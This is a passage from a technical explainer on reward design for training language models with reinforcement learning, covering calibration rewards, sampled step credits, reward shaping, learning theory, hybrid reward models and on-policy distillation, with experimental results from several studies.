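The squared error is called the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who introduced it in 1950 to grade weather forecasts. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is never negative and is zero only at q = p, so the expected reward peaks when the model states its true chance of being right. For p = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.2. The peak is p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

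Other ways of scoring forecasts can break this second property. The log score, a common one, adds ln q to the reward after a correct answer and ln(1 − q) after a wrong one. A model that is correct with probability p = 0.6 and states that confidence would earn −0.07 on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

The reward can take any value from −1 to 1, but the checker observes only whether the answer is right. Once the model has written its answer and its stated probability q, only two rewards are possible, so the check conveys at most one bit. A group of entirely wrong answers can still produce an update if their stated probabilities differ, but that update only trains the model to be less confident.

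For a given stated confidence q, a correct answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, so the difference is 2 points at q = 1 and zero at q = 0. A policy that came to state near-zero confidence in every answer would therefore gain little reward by improving its answers, even though the reward is highest when the policy is both accurate and honest about its confidence.

A higher score on one rollout doesn't mean a better confidence estimate. If the probability of being right is p = 0.6, an honest model that states 0.6 scores 0.84 when it is right, while an overconfident model that states 1 scores 1. When they are wrong, the honest model scores −0.36 and the overconfident one −1, so the honest model scores higher only on average.

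### What models learned about their confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that some answers were uncertain. Their main measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, so a perfect score is zero.

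| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward barely lowered accuracy. In a similar experiment on mathematics, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The second row comes from a model that was never trained to state its confidence, so the third row is a fairer comparison. The improvement over the third row is modest, but the separate confidence model requires training and running a second large network.

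Low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful estimates. A model that is right 62% of the time could state 62% confidence in every answer and have zero calibration error, without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Its average squared error would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. The trained model's was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone, so stating the same well-chosen confidence every time could provide most of the improvement on HotpotQA. The trained model did also learn to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones somewhat, giving a random correct answer higher confidence than a random wrong one 69% of the time, where chance is 50%.

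Later work is mixed on whether this carries over to new subjects. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a reward based only on the squared error lowered the calibration error on general-knowledge questions from 0.42 to 0.16. On GSM8K's word problems, which the model wasn't trained on, the error barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.33. The model did get better there at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, going from 54% to 67% by the same measure.

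*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the approach from one answer to a distribution over several, and *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in both its reasoning and its answer. An answer key can show whether the final answer is right, but it can't directly check the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

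## Step scores estimated by sampling: what density costs

An answer key covers only final answers, but a trainer can use it to score the steps of a solution. The trainer cuts the solution off partway through, has the policy finish it several times from that point, and checks the answers. The share of correct answers estimates the value of the unfinished solution, meaning the policy's chance of success from there. Each segment's score is the change in estimated value from its start to its end, so every segment gets its own score even though the checker returns only 0 or 1.

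Suppose the policy solves a problem in 3 of 10 attempts. In another attempt, the first segment sets up the right equation, and 7 of 10 continuations from there succeed. The second segment contains a sign error, and only 2 of 10 continuations from there correct it. The third segment keeps the error and reaches a wrong answer.

| Point in the solution | Value | Credit for the segment just finished |
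|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | |
| After segment 1 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| After segment 2 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| End, wrong answer | 0 | −0.2 |

GRPO would give all three segments the same negative weight. With step credits, the sound first segment gets a positive one, and the sign error gets the largest penalty. The credits add up to −0.3. Each value between the start and the end enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so for any solution

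sum of credits = final reward − starting value

The step credits for a correct solution to the same problem would add up to 0.7, no matter how its value changed along the way. GRPO estimates the same total by subtracting the group's mean reward from the solution's reward, but it applies the result to every token instead of dividing it among the segments, as step credits do.

The added detail comes from new observations, because the checker examines 20 more answers for the two cuts inside this solution. The policy writes the continuations but doesn't score them, so anyone with the saved continuations can recompute the credits, though sampling new ones will give slightly different numbers. The standard error of a value v estimated from k continuations is √(v(1 − v)/k), or 0.25 for v = 0.5 and k = 4. The credit for a segment that leaves the value at 0.5 would then vary around zero with a standard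 deviation of about 0.35.

### Reward shaping

Step credits are closely related to potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999 in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. A designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state of a task and adds this to the reward for each step:

extra reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in these examples. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the extra reward doesn't change which policies are best, whatever the potential. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, the extra rewards in any attempt add up to the negative of the starting potential, which is the same for every attempt at a problem. If the potential of an unfinished solution is its value, the shaped rewards in the example are exactly +0.4, −0.5 and −0.2.

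Scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of completing the proof avoids rewarding legal steps that lead nowhere. Rewriting n² as n · n and back again leaves that chance where it started, so the two steps' scores sum to zero. Choosing to prove the impossible half of "3 = 4 or 3 = 3" drops the chance to zero, because no continuation can succeed.

Rewarding the values themselves would lose this protection. A solution that stays at a value of 0.7 for ten steps would collect 7 points without making any progress. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a general version of this contrast. When the step reward is the change in value under any fixed policy, the policy that maximizes it also maximizes the original reward, whereas rewarding the values themselves can make a poor policy score best.

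The shaping guarantee applies to the total reward of an attempt, so a wrong value can still mislead training if the trainer weights each segment only by its own credit. Suppose the value after the first segment were recorded as 0.1 instead of 0.7. The total would still be −0.3, but the credits would be −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2, so the trainer would penalize the sound segment and reward the sign error. Sampling errors like this average out over many solutions, but the systematic errors of a learned value network may not.

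Values also depend on the policy. A valid step toward a method that the policy can't carry out gets little credit, and if no continuation succeeds, every value is zero and no step gets credit.

### VinePPO

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces the value network in PPO with sampled values. This is practical for language models because a program can restart generation from any point by feeding the partial text back in. The method samples nine continuations at each reasoning step, uses the change in value across the step as the advantage of every token in it, and then discards the continuations.

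Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on MATH and GSM8K using a binary reward for correct answers. On MATH, each VinePPO iteration took up to five times as long as a PPO iteration for the small model and up to twice as long for the large one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy with one-ninth of the updates and in one-third of the time for the small model. For the large model, it needed 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.5 times less time. The researchers had tuned the settings for PPO, so the settings probably didn't favor VinePPO.

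To find out why PPO did worse, the researchers estimated the true value at each step from 256 continuations. PPO's network came within 0.05 of this value no more than 65% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for VinePPO. For most of training, the network was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. It had looked well trained by a standard measure, because it explained 70% to 90% of the variation in final rewards. A network can probably do that by recognizing which problems are easy, even if it can't tell a good step from a bad one.

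VinePPO also beat GRPO when both trained on 64 solutions per question, but that count excludes VinePPO's continuations, which can contain far more text than the solutions. A ten-step solution, for example, has nine cuts between steps. If the policy samples nine continuations at each cut, and they average half the length of a solution, it generates about 40 solutions' worth of extra text for every solution it trains on.

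### Counting every token

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, asked whether step credits are still worthwhile when the computation used to generate the continuations is counted. They did 1,668 training runs on six models with up to 4 billion parameters, and gave competing methods the same limit on generated tokens or GPU time. Before each study, they wrote down its hypotheses and main comparisons.

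The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with numeric answers. They cut each solution at five fixed positions, sampled four continuations from each cut, and added the resulting credits to the usual GRPO advantage. Continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens, which matches a rough calculation. If the cuts are evenly spaced, the 20 continuations average half the length of a solution, so the policy generates about ten solutions' worth of continuations for each solution, or 10/11 (91%) of all tokens.

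With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, training with step credits made 50 updates, while ordinary GRPO made 584. The ranking depended on what Singh and colleagues held equal:

| Held equal | Step credits compared with ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |
| GPU time | −7.8 points |

The scores are accuracies on 200 held-out problems. The deficit at equal tokens comes from five pairs of runs with different random seeds. In a repetition with twelve new seeds, the deficit was 14.9 points. It was 8 to 10 points for three Qwen3 models and 9.8 points on GSM8K.

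The deficit is smaller at equal time because continuations take little time to generate for their length. A GPU can produce many of them at once, and the trainer doesn't compute updates from them. Using up the token budget took 0.14 hours with step credits and 0.43 hours with ordinary GRPO.

Sampling fewer continuations narrowed the gap:

| Continuations per cut | Gap at equal tokens | Gap at equal time |
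|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

With one continuation per cut, every estimated value is 0 or 1. More continuations make the values more precise, but this did little good because most of the noise in the update came from which problems and solutions happened to be in the batch. With four continuations, their randomness accounted for only about 4% of the update's average squared size. Kazemnejad and colleagues, in contrast, found that nine continuations gave higher accuracy than one or three, and in less time. Their recipe differs in many ways, including where it cuts the solutions and how often it reuses each batch, and neither paper isolates the cause of the disagreement.

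Singh and colleagues then tried to give step credits a better chance. They doubled the length limit to about 770 tokens and let four variants train for as long as ordinary GRPO needed to use up its token budget:

| Variant | Gap at equal time |
|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −3.3 |
| One continuation per cut | −1.1 |
| VinePPO-style, several updates per batch | −1.1 |
| Also training on the continuations | −5.2 |

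None of the variants beat ordinary GRPO. The deficit with one continuation is uncertain because its 95% interval, −2.8 to +0.5, includes zero. Training on the continuations uses text that the other variants discard, but each iteration took 45 seconds, compared with 6 for ordinary GRPO.

### Predicting values instead of sampling them

Using a learned model to predict values avoids sampling continuations. Singh and colleagues fitted a linear model to predict the chance of success at each cut from the policy's internal activations. They then either credited each segment with the change in predicted value or subtracted the predicted value from the final reward.

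With the same number of tokens, crediting the changes left accuracy about the same (−0.4 points), while subtracting the value raised it by 0.7 points. But that gain appeared only in the last evaluation, and fitting the model increased training time by almost a quarter. With equal training time, crediting the changes trailed by 1.2 points and subtracting the value trailed by 0.7.

Like the value networks in the VinePPO study, the linear model wasn't very good at estimating how well a particular solution was going. Its average squared error was 0.057, compared with 0.010 for estimates from four continuations and 0.076 for always predicting the average value.

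### Testing an update without training

Full training runs are expensive, so researchers sometimes test a reward by checking whether its updates point in a useful direction. Singh and colleagues estimated the direction h in parameter space that would raise accuracy fastest, using separate samples, and compared it with the update u from each reward:

efficiency = (average of u · h)² / average of |u|²

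The numerator is larger when updates point toward higher accuracy, and the denominator is larger when they are noisier. With four continuations, step credits were 1.56 times as efficient as ordinary GRPO per update but 0.145 times as efficient per token. The versions with one, two and four continuations ranked in the same order on the test as in training.

It was less reliable for predicting the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues assumed that a reward with 0.145 times the efficiency would need about seven times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. On that assumption, the version with four continuations should have reached 27.5%, but it reached 26.3%. Across five rewards, the forecasts were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high. These errors are small next to a deficit of 15 points, but as large as the gains researchers usually hope to detect.

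Step credits can also lower accuracy when they push the update in a good direction. A separate experiment used a higher learning rate and gave the step credits a large weight. The part of the update that only step credits could produce stayed almost perfectly aligned with the estimated best direction, yet accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The policy became more random and moved far from its starting point, which suggests that the updates were too large, even though the signal was useful. With smaller weights, training with step credits ended within 3 points of ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, so even the lead that step credits give per update may depend on the settings.

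### Spending the effort on choosing problems

Singh and colleagues also tested a way to get more from a binary reward with less computation. To avoid uniform groups, they filtered for problems the policy would solve about half the time. In each iteration, a linear model predicted the policy's success on 24 problems from its activations at the end of the prompt. They then trained on the six problems with predictions nearest 50% and two others chosen at random. The predictions take some computing time but don't require generating any tokens.

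The filter improved two of the six models on the main set of problems:

| Lead over ordinary GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| Equal time | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Equal tokens, 1,543 new test problems | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| Equal tokens, GRPO with a retuned learning rate | 0.0 | +0.5 |

The last row shows that changing the learning rate closed most or all of the gap. Doubling it was enough for ordinary GRPO to catch up on Qwen3-0.6B. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a rate that started twice as high and fell steadily to zero brought it within half a point. The filter mostly gave training a head start, and its lead on Qwen3-0.6B shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 when Singh and colleagues trained for twice as long.

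The gain came from choosing the right problems, since picking eight of the 24 at random gave no improvement. The filter produced more groups with mixed rewards in nearly every setting, but accuracy rose in only some, so the additional mixed groups don't fully explain the gain. The filter tended to help when the policy was likely to fail most of the 24 problems, so that aiming for 50% meant choosing easier ones. This rule correctly predicted the results of five of six later tests, although four of those five predictions were that there would be no gain. The best evidence is that changing the filter's target to 25%, which made it choose harder problems, eliminated the gain on both models.

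With the same number of tokens, *DAPO*'s method of replacing uniform groups scored 1.8 points lower than ordinary GRPO, because the discarded groups had used some of those tokens.

### How far the results extend

Most of the experiments with step credits used one small model and short solutions. The untrained model hit the original limit of 380 tokens in 73% of its solutions, so part of what it learned was to finish within the limit. With the longer limit, the deficit at equal tokens fell from 14.3 points to 6.6. A solution thousands of tokens long has more places to go wrong, which could make step credits more useful. Five cuts would still take about the same number of tokens relative to the solution's length, but each credit would cover a longer stretch of the solution, and adding cuts would take more tokens.

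The token budget allowed only about 50 updates with four continuations per cut. Ordinary GRPO made 584, an obvious advantage that early in training, and the gap might narrow as its performance levels off. Singh and colleagues also didn't tune the learning rate for each method, although a method that makes fewer but better updates may work best with a higher one.

They describe their VinePPO-style variant as an adaptation, not a reproduction. The original VinePPO cut solutions at every reasoning step, sampled nine continuations from each cut, and started from models already fine-tuned on the task. Its time savings were measured against PPO, which also has to train a value network. So VinePPO can be faster than PPO even if ordinary GRPO is faster than both.

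The right sampling budget also depends on whether problems or compute are scarcer. Kazemnejad and colleagues argue that difficult problems with checkable answers are in short supply, and VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy. A developer with plenty of compute but few problems might reasonably use it to sample continuations. For a developer with many problems and a fixed number of GPUs, the matched-budget results are the better guide, at least for small models.

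### Are outcomes harder to learn from than steps?

These experiments compare particular algorithms. Theorists have asked more generally how many attempts any learner needs if it observes only the outcome of each attempt, compared with one that observes a reward for every step.

Jia and colleagues studied offline learning, where the learner has n recorded attempts and can't make new ones. Each attempt has H steps with hidden rewards, and the learner observes only their sum. It can still estimate the step rewards by choosing, from a set of N candidate reward functions, the one whose sums fit the records best. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in predicting how well a policy performs is then at most proportional to

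H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

C measures how well the records cover the policy's behavior. It is the largest ratio of how often the policy takes an action in some state to how often that action in that state appears in the records. The formula contains only a modest power of H, so Jia and colleagues concluded that learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder.

Much depends on C. Suppose the recorded attempts chose between two actions by coin flip at each of 20 steps, and the policy always makes the same 20 choices. That exact sequence is 1,048,576 times as common under the policy as in the records. But if the state is just the step number, the policy makes each of its choices only twice as often as the recorded attempts did, so C is 2. The proof relies on different paths passing through the same states. Each beginning then occurs with many endings, so errors in the estimated rewards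 can't cancel out in every combination.

Language models don't usually satisfy this condition. The state is the entire text so far, so once two solutions differ by a word, they never reach the same state again, and C is as large as the ratio for whole solutions. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for token-by-token training. The theorem also assumes that step rewards add up and that the true reward function is among the candidates.

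Ren and Xie (2026) later proved, in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, that when only whole attempts are scored, getting within ε of the best policy takes about H⁴/ε² attempts with good coverage, where H is the number of steps. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better. This is H times as many attempts as with step rewards, or roughly 20 times as many for a task with 20 steps.

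The amount of extra data needed can be far larger under other assumptions. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) let the learner make new attempts and again found an extra factor of about H when coverage is good. They also constructed tasks with only two steps and d unknown parameters, where the number of attempts needed grows exponentially in d if the learner observes the sum of the rewards, but only as d² if it observes a separate reward for each step.

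Ren and Xie found a similar barrier when an attempt succeeds only if every step does. This is closer to how a mathematics solution works than adding up rewards for each step. Learning from outcomes can then take on the order of 2^H attempts, even with good coverage of individual actions.

Learning from binary outcomes is sometimes easier. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, assumed that an attempt's chance of success rises smoothly, along a logistic curve, with a weighted sum of its features. A learner can then improve steadily from one success-or-failure label per attempt. Their guarantee weakens as 1/(p(1 − p)) grows, where p is the chance of success, so it is weakest when some attempts are almost certain to succeed or fail.

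The policy's starting ability matters most in the all-or-nothing case. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) analyzes a policy that begins by guessing between two options at each of H steps and learns only from fully correct attempts. After i successes, the expected wait for the next one is

(1 + e^(−ηi))^H attempts

where η is the size of each update. For H = 20 and η = 1, the first success takes about a million attempts on average, the next takes 526, and the two after that take 13 and 3. Almost the whole cost is the wait for the first success. A policy that already gets each step right 95% of the time would need fewer than three attempts. Pretraining can put a model in that position, which helps to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero could learn from final answers. For a poor starting model, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that training on final answers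 can fail to teach even very simple combinations of skills.

If a process reward marks the correct beginning of each attempt, the bound in *Save the Good Prefix* grows only slightly faster than H. But when success is rare, finding these beginnings by sampling takes many continuations, because each one is another attempt that usually fails. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model picks each letter of a string at random from a, b and c, and the string is correct if it contains no c. For 20 letters, a correct string takes about 3,300 attempts on average. A program given the value of every beginning could reject each c as it appeared and would need only about 30 letters in total. To estimate the value of a single good first letter by sampling, the trainer would need about 2,200 continuations to see one success, while a rule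 that checks for the letter c needs no continuations.

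## Dense scores supplied by another model

When a trainer samples continuations, every score still comes from the answer key, but generating the extra text takes a lot of compute. A second model can score a whole solution, or every token in it, in a single pass. But nobody can follow how the model reached its scores, so these rewards are only partly verifiable, or not verifiable at all.

### Ranking answers within the checker's verdicts

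*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) introduced HERO, a method in which an answer checker sorts solutions into right and wrong, and a reward model ranks solutions only within each group. A reward model is a neural network trained on comparisons to give better responses higher scores.

For each problem, HERO splits the group of rollouts into those the checker accepts and those it rejects. Within each part, it rescales the reward model's score s:

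u = (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The reward is then

- −α + 2αu for a rejected answer,
- 1 − β + 2βu for an accepted one.

With α = β = 0.05, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. Every accepted answer scores higher than every rejected one as long as α + β is below 1.

Suppose the reward model gives its highest score to a wrong answer. The last three columns show the GRPO advantages under three rewards:

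| Answer | Model's score | HERO reward | Checker only | Model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 6 | 0.05 | −1.00 | +1.43 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | 2 | −0.05 | −1.00 | −0.65 | −1.09 |
| Right | 4 | 1.05 | +1.00 | +0.39 | +1.09 |
| Right | 1 | 0.95 | +1.00 | −1.17 | +0.90 |

The reward model can only slightly adjust the checker's verdict in this mixed group, but it alone determines the advantages in a uniform group. If four wrong answers have model scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5, their HERO rewards differ by at most 0.1, but GRPO's normalization turns them into advantages of −1.18, −0.51, +0.17 and +1.52. A smaller α would give the same advantages. HERO therefore produces updates where the checker alone produces none, but in those groups the policy learns only from the reward model's scores.

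Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 problems whose answers were easy to check by program, hard to check, or a mixture of the two. The table gives average accuracy on four tests with easy-to-check answers and two with hard-to-check answers, which GPT-4o graded. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 on the easy-to-check tests and 47.1 on the hard-to-check ones.

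| Training problems | Easy tests: model only | Easy tests: checker only | Easy tests: HERO | Hard tests: model only | Hard tests: checker only | Hard tests: HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO did best in every comparison. When the training answers were hard to check, training with the checker alone made the model slightly worse on the easy tests. The reward model's results on all four easy tests are identical for the hard and mixed training sets, so one of those rows may contain a copying error. With a weaker starting model, HERO's average lead over the checker was 2 to 7 points.

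Most of the benefit seems to come from ranking the wrong answers. With graded rewards for wrong answers only, the average on the easy tests rose from 59.4 to 61.4. A reward model ten times as large made little difference.

HERO also multiplies all of a problem's rewards by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the reward model's scores are more spread out. Tao and colleagues report that this raised the easy-test average from 60.8 to 62.0. But GRPO's usual normalization would cancel the weight unless the trainer applied the weight after normalizing or skipped the division by the standard deviation.

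Tao and colleagues compared the reward model and the checker separately with labels of correctness on 750 responses to problems with hard-to-check answers. The checker they used for training never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected 32% of the right ones. With a cutoff at a score of 3, the reward model accepted 84% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones. They did not directly measure how often the two agreed, but these figures imply agreement on between 59% and 76% of the responses. The reward model can partly make up for the checker's strictness by ranking a wrongly rejected answer above the others, but it would be a poor replacement for the checker.

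### An accurate reward can still teach slowly

HERO's gains in uniform groups illustrate a more general result about reward models. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, or how often it ranks two outputs in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy can learn very slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model if the model gives nearly the same score to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce.

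They measure this by the variance of the reward under the policy, which equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two sampled outputs. They proved that the time a policy-gradient algorithm needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

variance^(−1/3)

A binary reward with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.001, so the minimum time grows by a factor of about 6. The theorem gives only a lower limit, so the actual slowdown can be much larger. It also assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples.

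In their experiments, Razin and colleagues treated one strong reward model as the true reward, so that they could measure the accuracy of others. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several rewards, including these four:

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's own outputs | 0.630 | 66% |
| Model trained on other outputs | 0.314 | 59% |
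| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with smaller differences, same ranking | 0.111 | 100% |

The last reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of passes through the data, even training on the true reward worked less well than training on a learned reward model. The learned model lost this advantage with longer training. The true reward leveled off sooner than it did when the policy trained on it directly, and it can fall as the policy exploits the learned model's errors.

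After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's outputs, and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow.

Variance reflects the size of the differences between rewards, which a count of bits ignores. If a policy earns 0.500 half the time and 0.501 the other half, its reward conveys one bit, the same as if the rewards were 0 and 1. But the differences are so small that an algorithm using them directly as weights would hardly change the policy. GRPO largely removes this problem by normalizing the rewards.

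An informative reward has to separate the outputs that the current policy produces and put them in roughly the right order. High variance doesn't guarantee this, since random rewards can have it too. Because policies produce different outputs, the same reward can be informative for one policy and nearly useless for another. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the language model being trained.

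### A teacher that scores every token

A reward model usually gives one score per response. On-policy distillation gives one per token. The policy, here called the student, writes a solution, and a stronger model, the teacher, reads it and reports how probable it would have found each token at that point. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) uses the difference in log-probabilities as the token's advantage:

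advantage = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.61. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is +0.47. The calculation uses no answer key. The average advantage can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, so the student scores highest by copying the teacher exactly.

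In one example, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began the mistaken line of reasoning. The wrong final answer, which is all an answer checker would have tested, got almost no penalty because it was predictable given that reasoning.

The reported savings in computing are large, but they come from different comparisons. Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate 400,000 worked solutions, which scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. By extrapolation, reaching 70% through more imitation would have taken 9 times as much computing, or 30 times including the computing needed to generate the extra solutions. The Qwen team reported a comparison with reinforcement learning,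 in which distillation scored 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours and reinforcement learning scored 67.6% after 17,920.

The largest figure, 50 to 100 times less computing, comes from a third experiment. The lab trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a copy of the model from before that training. The copy matched the teacher's performance in fewer than 10 steps. This comparison leaves out the 70 steps that produced the teacher, so it measures how much less computing it takes to copy a skill than to discover it. In a related test, the student came close to the teacher's level after training on 5,120 solutions to a single problem. The student could hardly have learned that much from the answer to one problem, so nearly all of the information must have come from the teacher.

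### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

In Gernitis's short runs, per-token rewards from a larger model did worse than a reward for the final answer. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that a teacher can outscore the student on every benchmark and still teach it nothing.

In one experiment, the same 1.5-billion-parameter student was trained separately with two teachers. The first was a copy of the student that had been trained with reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The second was a 7-billion-parameter model from the student's family, and the student didn't improve at all with it, even though this teacher was slightly better at mathematics than the first.

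They then reversed the direction, using the improved 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student. The 7-billion-parameter teacher scored slightly higher than this student, but training with it brought the student back down to about its level before reinforcement learning. Using the original 1.5-billion-parameter model as the teacher had almost the same effect. Li and colleagues conclude that the 7-billion-parameter model and the original 1.5-billion-parameter model had learned the same patterns from the same data, so the student could learn little new from the larger one.

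Averaged over a whole solution, the failed teacher's scores ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that the failed teacher's scores for individual tokens pulled the parameters in conflicting directions and largely canceled out, but they haven't tested this. Whatever the cause, a reward can distinguish good outputs from bad ones and still produce updates that don't improve the model.

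Scores also become less reliable further into a solution, as the student's text drifts from anything the teacher would write. When the teacher took over from the student after 1,000 tokens, accuracy rose by 37 percentage points over the student's own continuation, but when it took over after 16,000 tokens, accuracy rose by only 2 points. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best in training, and runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable late in training. This is a serious limitation because a single final reward provides the least information per token in long solutions.

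### Spending checked answers on a larger model

If copying is cheap and discovery expensive, it may make sense to let a large model do the discovering. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, proposed this in May 2026 for developers who have few problems with checkable answers. Their procedure has four stages:

1. Train a large model with GRPO and a binary reward.
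2. Have a small model imitate the large model's solutions, matching its probabilities for each next token.
3. Let the small model write its own solutions, and use the large model to score every token.
4. If some checked problems are left over, train the small model on them with GRPO.

The second stage brings the small model close enough to the teacher for the third stage to work. Without the second stage, the small model often writes tokens to which the teacher assigns extremely low probability, and a few huge penalties dominate the update.

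In the main experiment, the student was Qwen3-1.7B, and the problems came from a set of about 17,000. The table shows accuracy after the first three stages, in percent:

| Source of the training signal | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checks on the student's own solutions | 75.9 | 19.8 |
| 8B teacher, as released | 71.5 | 15.0 |
| 8B teacher that had imitated a stronger model | 76.9 | 22.1 |
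| 1.7B teacher trained with GRPO | 76.5 | 20.6 |
| 8B teacher trained with GRPO | 79.3 | 25.2 |
| 14B teacher trained with GRPO | 78.6 | 24.6 |

The fourth row is the most useful for judging density because its teacher is the same size as the student. The student gets a score for every token but no help from a more capable model. Accuracy on MATH was only 0.6 points higher than with direct training, less than the standard error of 0.8 to 0.9 points. Most of the gain in the fifth row must therefore come from what the larger model learned during its own training, which the dense scores passed on to the student.

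Sang and colleagues argue that dense teaching helps only if the teacher has first learned from rewards. The third row doesn't quite fit this claim, because its teacher had only imitated another model's solutions and still produced a better student than direct GRPO did. A safer conclusion is that the teacher needs to be good at the task in a way the student can learn. Thinking Machines Lab also got good results using Qwen3-8B as released.

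The main pattern held in two other experiments. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, MATH accuracy was 59.8% after direct GRPO, 55.4% with a 70-billion-parameter teacher as released, and 62.1% after that teacher had been trained with GRPO. In programming, scores on the HumanEval benchmark were 87.9%, 87.5% and 91.2%, in the same order.

The fourth stage also helped. Sang and colleagues used half of the problems for the first three stages, which brought the small model to 75.4% on MATH. GRPO on the other half then raised it to 78.5%, while the same number of updates on the first half raised it only to 75.7%. Using every problem for the teacher gave a slightly higher score of 79.3%.

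The procedure needs fewer checked problems, but with the 8B teacher it took about four times as many GPU hours as direct GRPO. The student reached only 76.1% when trained directly for about that many GPU hours, so the extra computing alone doesn't explain the gain. However, the standard errors reflect variation between test problems, not between repeated training runs.

### Learning from the text of an error message

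A teacher can be the same model with more information, rather than a larger model. When a program fails a test, the checker may report a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it, but the usual reward reduces this to 0. It would be hard to express the message as any fixed score, because what the message means depends on the program.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the message itself. Their method, SDPO, works as follows:

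1. The model writes a program, and the checker runs it.
2. The model receives the question again, this time with the error message or with a correct program from the same group, if there is one.
3. Without writing anything new, it recalculates the probability of each token in the original program.
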